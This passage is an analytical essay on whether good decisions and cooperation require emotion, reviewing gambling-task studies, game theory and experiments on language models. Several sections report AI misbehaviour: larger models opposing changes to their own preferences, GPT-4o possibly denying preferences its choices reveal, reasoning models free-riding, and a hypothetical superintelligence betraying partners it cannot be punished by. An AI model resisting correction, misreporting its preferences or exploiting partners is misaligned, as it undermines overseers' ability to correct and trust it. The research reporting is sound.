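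In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues measured how well players' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating and so indicates an emotional response. They also paused the game from time to time to ask what players knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card, and most could say confidently which were good by about the 80th. But before they reported any hunch, their skin had begun to respond when they were about to choose from a bad deck, and they had begun to prefer the good decks.

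The patients' skin responded after they won or lost, but not beforehand, and they kept choosing badly. Several worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowing the facts isn't enough for good decisions and isn't always necessary.

### How much the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they reported. Bechara and colleagues had asked open questions about what players knew and felt. Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy people the same questions, and asked another 20 for more specific information, such as a rating of each deck and its average result over ten cards. The detailed questions revealed useful knowledge much earlier in the game. If players already knew which decks were better, unconscious feelings are not needed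 to explain their choices.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is conscious of the facts. Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin responses, so they could not rule out a role for feelings. They had also found that healthy players described the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Bechara and colleagues took this as further evidence that something has to connect knowledge to action.

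Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might simply have trouble reversing what they had learned at the start, when the bad decks paid well. Bechara and colleagues answered that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to abandon a habit. That reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it much less informative about machines, because a program that lowers its estimate of a deck after a loss also has a stop signal. Hoey and MacKinnon themselves object to giving such mechanisms emotional names.

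Another possibility is that the patients gave too much weight to the latest card. Bechara and colleagues cite a statistical analysis that found this pattern. The patients left a bad deck after a loss, but they returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. A player who remembers only the last card from deck B will usually remember a win. Damage to another part of the frontal lobe, used for working memory, also makes players do badly, so poor performance on the task does not by itself show a lack of emotion.

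Chiu and colleagues found that the healthy players in Maia and McClelland's study had not done especially well. Choosing at random would give an average of 50 cards from the good decks. The group that answered the original questions drew 58.6, and the group that answered the detailed questions drew 63.55. Both groups drew only about 14 cards from deck A, but they drew 27 and 22 from deck B, which is just as bad. Chiu and colleagues conclude that frequent wins attracted the players. They report that 58 of the 86 articles in an earlier review showed a similar pattern. If these players used their feelings to avoid bad decks, this was not very effective for deck B.

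A card from a good deck gains $25 on average and a card from a bad deck loses $25, so the two groups' choices were worth about $430 and $680. A program could draw ten cards from each deck, add up the results, and take the remaining 60 cards from a deck that made money. It would break even on the first 40 cards and finish $1,500 ahead. If it sampled only five cards from each deck, it would initially prefer deck B, but a running total would correct this once the large penalty arrived. The program needs memory, arithmetic and a rule that makes it act on the result.

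### When weaker emotions pay

Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions sometimes lead to worse decisions, and that patients who lack normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on certain tasks. The best-known example is *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv et al., 2005), which Bechara and Damasio co-wrote. Each participant got $20 for a 20-round investment game. In each round, they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. A losing bet cost the dollar, and a winning one returned $2.50.

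A bet costs $1 and returns ½ × $2.50 = $1.25 on average. Someone who bet every time would expect to finish with $25 and would have only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than the $20 they could have kept by not betting. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of the rounds and finished with about $25.70 on average, while healthy participants bet in about 58% and finished with about $22.80. Healthy participants became more reluctant to bet after a round in which they had bet, whether they had won or lost, although earlier tosses have no effect on the next one.

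About half of the patients' lead was luck. Betting in 84% of rounds should earn about $24.20 on average, and betting in 58% about $22.90, a difference of only $1.30. The difference in how often people bet is better evidence than the difference in earnings.

The two results are consistent if the patients were less deterred by losses. Caution helps in the gambling task because the decks with the largest rewards also have the largest penalties, but it hurts in the investment game because the risky option is the better one. The experimenters' choice of payoffs determined which attitude to risk did better, so neither result shows that emotion improves or harms decisions in general. An agent that estimated the expected value of each option would do well in both games.

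### Injured brains and unfeeling machines

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* describes how older regions of the brain became part of new networks as mammals evolved, leaving the cortex and the regions beneath it highly integrated. Older structures also constrained how new abilities developed. Damage to such a brain may be like a power steering failure in a modern car, which makes the car harder to steer than an old one that never had power steering, because its designers assumed the pump would be working. Removing emotion from the brain shows how much the rest had come to rely on it, but not how well a system built without emotion could decide.

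The patients do show that an intelligent person can understand a situation, explain which option is better, and still choose the other one. An econ cannot do this, but a real machine might. Upreti and colleagues describe language models that fail to act on the signals they have of their own reliability. A designer therefore has to make sure that a machine's knowledge controls its behaviour. Human brains may use feelings for this, while a machine could compare numerical estimates.

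Damasio's hypothesis also gives the body a part in decisions, since many of the signals it describes start as bodily reactions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) calls the hypothesis a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century view that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. It finds the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions rather overwhelming. As the review describes Damasio's account, the bodily reaction comes after the brain has evaluated the reward or danger, so a machine that had made the same evaluation could act on it directly. Damasio also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain imitates a bodily reaction without waiting for the body. So even if he is right about people, a machine might not need a body to have something equivalent.

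Card games and coin tosses are also very different from living with other people, the subject of Hoey and MacKinnon's argument. Bechara and colleagues cite one case that comes closer, a patient who became sociopathic after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but could still recall and reason about social knowledge. At least for this patient, knowing how people should treat each other was not enough to ensure good behavior. This counts against the idea that an accurate model of human feelings would make a machine behave well. But a paperclip maker that understood people and did not care about them would have the same problem, and its designers could try to fix it by changing what the machine valued.

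## Does cooperation require emotion?

Hoey and MacKinnon argue that groups survive better if their members cooperate in social dilemmas. But cooperating departs from individual rationality, they argue, so members need shared feelings to keep them cooperating. If they are right, a machine without affect would be a poor partner in these dilemmas, when a group most needs cooperation.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs in one of their tests of BayesAct:

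| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Player A gains a point by defecting whatever B does, scoring 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

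Groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but within a mixed group the defectors do best. The benefit to the group therefore doesn't explain why any particular member cooperates. Jung and Hoey cite the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that emotions motivate individuals to cooperate. Sympathy prompts people to help, gratitude prompts them to return favours, and guilt discourages them from cheating.

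### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in 1988. In one of his examples, Jones wants to steal a briefcase worth $200 from Smith. To get it back, Smith would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Smith cares only about money, he will let the theft go, and Jones, knowing this, will steal the briefcase. If Jones knows that Smith would be too angry to let it go, he will leave the briefcase alone. Acting on his anger would cost Smith money, but he rarely has to do it because people who expect him to are less likely to steal from him.

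Frank made a similar case for guilt and affection. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner, so others will seek them out, provided they can recognise the feeling. Frank thought they often can, because people have limited control over their faces and voices.

Anger therefore makes Smith willing to go to court and lets Jones see that he is willing. A machine could have the willingness without the anger, since its utility function could include a taste for revenge, as Omohundro suggested. Showing people that willingness is harder, because engineers can give a machine any facial expression they like, whereas a person's blush comes from the same feeling that will later stop them from cheating.

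### Helping without asking the price

People also value friends who help without first working out what they would give up. In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak published a model that explains why helping this way could benefit the helper too.

Suppose Ann and Ben each gain 1 point a day from their friendship, which has a 90% chance of surviving to the next day. The friendship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to each of them. Letting Ben down would end the friendship, but it would gain Ann 2 points on four days out of five and 30 points on the fifth. She can check that day's gain before she decides, and Ben can see whether she checks.

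If Ann checks and finds 30 points, she will take them, because the friendship is worth only 10. Ben loses 10 points when she lets him down, so he averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points a day with a friend who always checks. He does better to leave as soon as he sees her check. If Ann never checks, she would gain an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 points by letting Ben down. That is less than the 10 points the friendship is worth, so she stays loyal, and Ben trusts her because she doesn't check.

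Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, published in 2016. In one, participants could find out exactly how much helping somebody would cost before deciding whether to do it. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants were more likely to help without checking, or to decide quickly, when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more, and the helpers did later behave more honestly with other people's money.

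This is good evidence that people judge each other by how they decide as well as by what they do. But Ann could be entirely selfish and still choose not to look, because not looking earns her 10 points instead of 7.6, a reason any econ would accept. A machine would again have difficulty showing that it hadn't looked, since checking the price might take it a millisecond and nobody would see a pause. Its designers could instead withhold the price from it and let outsiders confirm this, which would require good auditing but no emotion.

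### Cooperation as a habit

Adam Bear and David Rand offered another explanation in 2016. In their model, agents sometimes meet a partner they will deal with again, so they can do better by cooperating, and sometimes a stranger they will never see again, so they do better by defecting. An agent can follow the same habit in both cases, or it can spend effort deliberating to find out which case it is in and respond accordingly. The effort required varies from one meeting to the next.

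If repeated dealings are rare, natural selection in the model favours agents that always defect and never deliberate. If repeated dealings are common enough, it favours agents that cooperate by habit but deliberate when this takes little effort. When these agents deliberate, they defect against strangers. Selection never favours agents that defect by habit and deliberate in order to cooperate.

An agent that cooperates by habit gains from deliberating only when it won't meet its partner again. Deliberating then saves it c, the number of points it would give up by cooperating. If p is the share of meetings with partners the agent will see again, deliberation is worth at most (1 − p) × c points per meeting on average. If p is 70% and the agent gives up 1 point by cooperating, it should deliberate only if it would lose less than 0.3 points by doing so.

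A superintelligence could deliberate with almost no time or effort, so by this formula it would do so every time. It would cooperate with partners it expected to meet again and cheat everybody else. In Bear and Rand's model, then, a fast machine has no reason to keep the habit. In Hoffman and colleagues' model it does, because Ann would lose her friend by checking, however quickly she did it.

It is uncertain whether people cooperate by habit. In Rand's earlier experiments, people who decided faster gave more, but the analysis De Neys cites found that limiting deliberation made little difference.

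### Repeated dealings

Calculating agents can also cooperate when they expect to meet again. Suppose A and B play the game in the table repeatedly. Each starts by cooperating, but will defect forever if the other ever defects. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. It is lower if the player is impatient or the game might end before then.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 points every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

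2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ ½.

Two selfish players can cooperate if each values a point in the next round at least half as much as a point now. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection.

This kind of cooperation doesn't require feelings, but the game must have no known end, and players must be able to see what others did. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect, however patient they are. A single mistake can also permanently end cooperation under the arrangement above, so practical strategies have to forgive some defections.

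The formula also shows why a superintelligence might be a dangerous partner. If it could gain 1,000 points from one betrayal, δ would have to be at least 998/999 for it to keep cooperating. If people could do almost nothing to it afterwards, P would be nearly as high as R and the threshold would again be close to 1, so the threat of losing their cooperation would do little to deter it.

Caring about the other player is more reliable. Suppose each player values a point for the other as much as α points for themselves. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2α and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3α and defecting is worth 1 + α. If α is more than ½, cooperating is better in both cases, even in a single round. People may get this concern for others from affection, but an econ could have it in its utility function.

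Hoey and MacKinnon expect agents to cooperate more when the situation is hard to predict, and they cite evidence that people give more to a group when risks are hard to evaluate. In repeated games, uncertainty can instead reduce cooperation, because players who become less sure that they will meet again give less weight to future rounds (a lower δ) and have less reason to cooperate. An experiment that varied uncertainty about the partner separately from uncertainty about future meetings could help show which effect matters more.

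### Reading the other player's code

Machines may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects, even against a copy with a single extra space. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another.

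In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a more flexible solution. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots can each prove that the other cooperates, rather than waiting for each other forever, even if their code is written differently. A variant called PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, but exploits programs that would cooperate with anybody.

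These programs must be simple enough to prove things about, which large neural networks are not. Each player must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run. People cannot meet either condition because they cannot write out their own decision procedures.

A partial solution is for the person to move first. The machine commits itself to cooperating if the person does, then waits for the person's move, so only the machine has to be transparent. But the person then needs to understand the machine's code or trust somebody who does, and many human dealings don't divide neatly into turns.

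In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory, a proposal about how a rational agent should choose. The agent treats its decision as the result of a calculation and considers every place where the same calculation happens. If A and B are copies of one program, they will either both cooperate or both defect. An agent that follows the theory compares the 2 points it gets if both cooperate with the 1 point it gets if both defect, and cooperates. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's.

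Copies are an extreme case. Suppose B's choice matches A's with probability q because they reason in similar ways. Cooperating is worth 2q to A and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is more than ¾. Two machines from the same developer might reach that level. A machine and a person probably reason too differently, and a person who cooperates out of loyalty would do so whatever the machine calculated.

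### BayesAct agents compared with human players

Jung and Hoey tested whether BayesAct agents play the prisoner's dilemma as people do. They had 169 agents on a network play for 60 rounds. In each round, every agent made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all its neighbours. In the default version, each agent saw itself and its opponents as some mixture of "friend", which fitted cooperating better, and "scrooge", which fitted defecting better.

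Researchers looked for five patterns previously found in human players, and report that BayesAct agents reproduced three clearly and a fourth in part. The agents' rate of cooperation did not depend on the shape of the network, defectors earned more than cooperators, and the agents divided into types, from those that always cooperated to those that always defected. Simpler agents that copied their neighbours reproduced only one of the five patterns.

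Two of these matches are weak evidence. Agents that tossed a coin every round would also cooperate equally often on every network, and the payoffs guarantee that they would earn more when they defected. A better test is whether agents respond to how others treat them. People cooperate more when more of their neighbours have just cooperated, but the default agents showed this pattern clearly in only 22% of the settings tested. In one example, they cooperated 50.5% of the time after most of their neighbours had cooperated and 49.1% after most had defected.

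The agents also failed to reproduce the decline in human cooperation, which typically starts at 55–70% and falls to 20–40% or less within about 20 rounds. The agents' rate usually changed by less than five percentage points. When Jung and Hoey replaced the default feelings with ones from a survey of people who had played the game, the agents responded to their neighbours more often but no longer divided into the human types. If shared feelings explain how people play, more accurate feelings should have improved the match with human behaviour in both respects.

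More calculation made the agents less cooperative. In one set of games, the default agents cooperated 49.8% of the time with almost no time to search for good moves, and 38.6% of the time with ten seconds. Their average score fell from 28.1 to 22.9. Hoey and MacKinnon would expect this, but the agents' limitations may explain it. Players scored 10 points for mutual cooperation, 11 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, so by the formula above a δ of only 0.1 would be enough to sustain cooperation between two players who punished defection. These agents hardly punished it, and with more time to search they probably found that they could defect without being punished.

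Jung and Hoey compared their agents with published results, so no people played against the agents. They also did not test an agent without emotion that had a good model of human players, and that comparison matters most to the argument about superintelligence.

### Learning to work with people

Experiments with real people show that a machine can be excellent at a task and still be bad at doing it with a human partner. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by making and delivering onion soup. Agents trained only with copies of themselves played very well with those copies but much worse with people. For instance, an agent might learn from playing with its copy to always walk clockwise around a counter, then get stuck when a person walks the other way.

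Carroll and colleagues also recorded pairs of people playing, trained a neural network to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that network as its partner. They then had 60 people play with the different agents in five kitchens. The new agent was a significantly better partner than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves.

In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without human data by having it play with a varied set of artificial partners, including early versions of those partners that were still bad at the game. The agent scored higher with people than one trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred playing with it. The agent had learned to adapt to partners with different habits and abilities.

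Both players in Overcooked share one score, so neither gains by cheating. Diplomacy is closer to a social dilemma, because its seven players compete to control a map of Europe but need allies who may betray them at any time. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent by self-play, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game without messages, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents whose training had started from human play.

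The same group then trained agents to maximise

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the agent's strategy, τ is a prediction of how people would play, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two of these agents had higher average scores than anybody else who played more than two games. Cicero, a related agent that also negotiated in ordinary language, played 40 games online in 2022. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

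Like BayesAct's penalty for deflection, the second term discourages an agent from acting in ways that people would not expect. But τ is a detailed prediction of moves, which the agents learned from records of past games, and it contains no scores for how good or powerful anyone seems. So these results support Hoey and MacKinnon's view that an agent among people benefits from following human conventions, but not their claim that it has to represent those conventions as feelings.

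To test that claim, researchers could give two machines the same human data and have both work with the same people. One machine would compress what it learned into a few affective dimensions, and the other could use any representation. If the first were consistently a better partner, even as both got more computing power, that would be evidence that cooperation requires affect.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

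Language models that write out their reasoning at length before answering offer a rough test of whether calculation undermines cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping them leaves the player with more points whatever the others do.

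GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Models built for reasoning, such as o1, also contributed less than ordinary counterparts such as GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

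But keeping the points is the correct choice for a selfish player who plays once, and the prompt did not mention any goal beyond the points. Li and Shirado also did not tell the models in advance that there would be more rounds, so at the start o1 had little reason to build trust. The experiment shows that reasoning made these models more selfish in a game that rewards selfishness.

Later studies differ on how general this is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The table compares the results for models with and without extended reasoning.

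| Experiment | Models | Cooperation without extended reasoning | Cooperation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, one round | GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 93% |
| Affonso, mostly ten rounds | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
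| | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Both experiments included DeepSeek models. The reasoning version cooperated less in a single round but more in Affonso's games, where players could respond to each other. One would expect roughly this from an agent that understands repeated play, although two perfectly rational players would defect in every round of a game with a known end.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated pattern. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens a round, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort and 12.6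 at high effort.

The extra effort did not make o3-mini's groups richer. At the high setting they earned 37 tokens per player per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment is the likely reason, since each act of punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared newer reasoning models with earlier models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The models played against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. The reasoning models cooperated 52–57% of the time overall, about as often as the more cooperative of the earlier models. They were much more selective, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

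de Melo and colleagues also had the models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the earlier ones did so only about 60% of the time. So some of what the earlier models did in the prisoner's dilemma may have come from confusion about the payoffs rather than from good or bad will. The two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the improvement.

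After each round, the models saw a picture of their partner's face. The earlier models cooperated about 55% of the time when the expressions suggested cooperative intentions and 44% when they suggested competitive ones. The face made no clear difference to the reasoning models as a group, though Gemini 3 still responded to it slightly. The partner's moves were better evidence of its intentions, since a partner who looks sorry and then exploits you again is probably not sorry. If capable machines rely mainly on each other's records, emotional signals will do less to keep them cooperating than Hoey and MacKinnon expect.

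Reasoning can still fail to produce cooperation when cooperating would be in an agent's interest. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models were instructed to maximise their long-term reward in games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 10 of 28 combinations of model and game, they cooperated at least 95% of the time however many past rounds they were shown. In the other 18, cooperation declined as they were shown more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when shown the last two rounds, but in only 21% when shown the last 80.

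Models given a longer history were more likely to focus on old defections and keep retaliating. Removing the written reasoning often softened the decline in cooperation, which supports the view that deliberation can harm cooperation. But Liu and colleagues also trained one model on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, and its cooperation with an 80-round history rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Better reasoning restored much of the cooperation without any added emotion.

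Some models fail to cooperate even when there is no dilemma. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximise their total revenue, and made it free to share the information that others needed. Groups of o3 agents completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperators would have, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50%. When the system automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, which shows that it could do its own part of the work. A small bonus for sharing helped models like o3, which had not been acting on the goal they were given.

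How developers train a model may matter more for cooperation than whether the model reasons. In Affonso's experiment, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its reasoning ability did. The two models faced different sets of opponents, but this cannot explain most of the gap, because after an opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

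The last round of a game is the closest these experiments come to Frank's problem, because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. People cooperate in about 10–20% of last rounds, according to studies Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57%, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Frank thought that people need emotions to stay honest when cheating would benefit them, and training seems to have given some models a similar disposition. We can't tell from their choices whether this disposition depends on anything like affect, because an econ that valued fairness highly enough would also cooperate in the last round.

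## How today's AI systems choose, and what emotion does to their choices

If Omohundro is right, the choices of AI systems should fit a single utility function better as the systems become more capable. Researchers can test this on language models by asking them thousands of questions about what they prefer. But model size, time to reason before answering, and task length have different effects on how consistently a model behaves.

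### Larger models and circular preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, to choose between two events at a time by answering "A" or "B". Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

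They then looked for a single utility scale that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of an event x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a value of 0 into a probability of 50% and a value of 1 into 84%. For example, if the parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and another event has 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6/0.6), or Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

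This kind of scale predicted choices better for more capable models, with capability measured by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences were also rarer in these models. If a model answered at random, about a quarter of all sets of three events would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models.

The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, even when the question gave no probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance, but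 the measured utilities still often failed to predict a model's answer.

However, larger models departed further from standard economic theory in how they valued delayed money. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve fit their valuations better, and the theory's exponential curve fit them worse. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at only $923. But it prefers $1,200 in 15 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at $480 and $455. If it pays a small fee to switch to the later payment, it will want to pay again a year later to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, but people with similar discount curves are prone to them.

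Consistent preferences can also be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny such a preference when asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as Omohundro would expect. They showed this opposition only in answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers do not claim that the models would actually resist such changes.

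### A harder test of consistency

A researcher can fit a utility scale to any finite set of rankings that contains no cycles. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether a model's preferences would extend sensibly to new cases. For each of 100 statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions, which produced 100 "value ladders" of seven rungs each. They kept only the ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, agreed about the order of the rungs.

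The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the rungs improve, a coherent model should choose them over a given statement at least as often as before. Suppose a model chooses the seven rungs at these rates:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

This curve passes, but a single dip would make it fail. If the fifth number were 0.48 instead of 0.65, for example, the model would choose the fifth rung less often than the fourth. The "strict monotonicity" score is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that pass.

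| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of these six models and lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

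The scores make the models look less consistent than they are. A curve has six steps, so a model that got each step right 91.5% of the time, independently, would pass on only about 59% of its curves. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between two rungs of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time. Its inconsistencies appeared when it compared the rungs with something else.

In another way the test is too easy, because a flat curve also passes. A model that prefers curing a disease to every possible pay rise will pass without responding to the size of the rise at all. That preference is coherent, but it makes the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, yet its average curve was notably flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its curves showed a statistically clear upward trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored far lower, but 86% of its curves showed such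 a trend.

The same problem affects the results on reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the strict score but reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from preferences too firm for the ladders to shift, rather than from more careful responses to each rung.

Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that human writing contains more real disagreement about freedom and that the models reproduce it. This is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

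### Choosing investments and prices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and how much its returns varied. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, which the researchers compare to System 1 thinking. Even so, the models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments with both lower expected returns and more variation.

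However, irrelevant changes, such as reordering the options or adding a third that was plainly worse, could affect how strongly a model preferred one of the original investments to the other. For example, if reordering lowers an option's score by 0.5, that option will still win if it was ahead by 2 points but lose if it was ahead by 0.2. So these models could look very consistent when one option was clearly better and still be unreliable when the options were close.

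All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. Risk aversion alone does not violate expected utility theory, since an ideally rational agent may value each extra dollar less. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Developers can therefore train a model to follow a utility function, at least for a narrow task, so coherence does not have to emerge on its own as models grow.

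Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a similar use of the theory in training. For instance, developers could ask a model for the probabilities of related events, then penalise it according to the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting its answers. The penalty would be zero only if the probabilities were consistent. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, the model should be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and $0.50 for one that returns $1 if it does not. The model would pay $1.10 and receive $1 whatever the weather, so the bettor would be guaranteed a profit of $0.10.

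Other researchers have already built bets and money pumps that exploit language models, according to Andrews. But in a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between pairs of goods more consistently than people had in comparable experiments. A later study found that models became much less consistent when researchers assigned them roles, such as economist. A model may have coherent preferences in one role and different ones in another, which makes it harder to say whose utility function a test has measured.

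### The hot mess conjecture

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory, almost the opposite of Omohundro's view, which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. To test it, he asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group considered something, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The study measured people's impressions, though, and people may regard a simple creature as coherent just because its goals are easy to describe.

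Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton used variance to mean how much a method's predictions change when it learns from different data. Here the model stays the same, and variance measures how much its answers change from one attempt to the next. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

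The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning and tasks that took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

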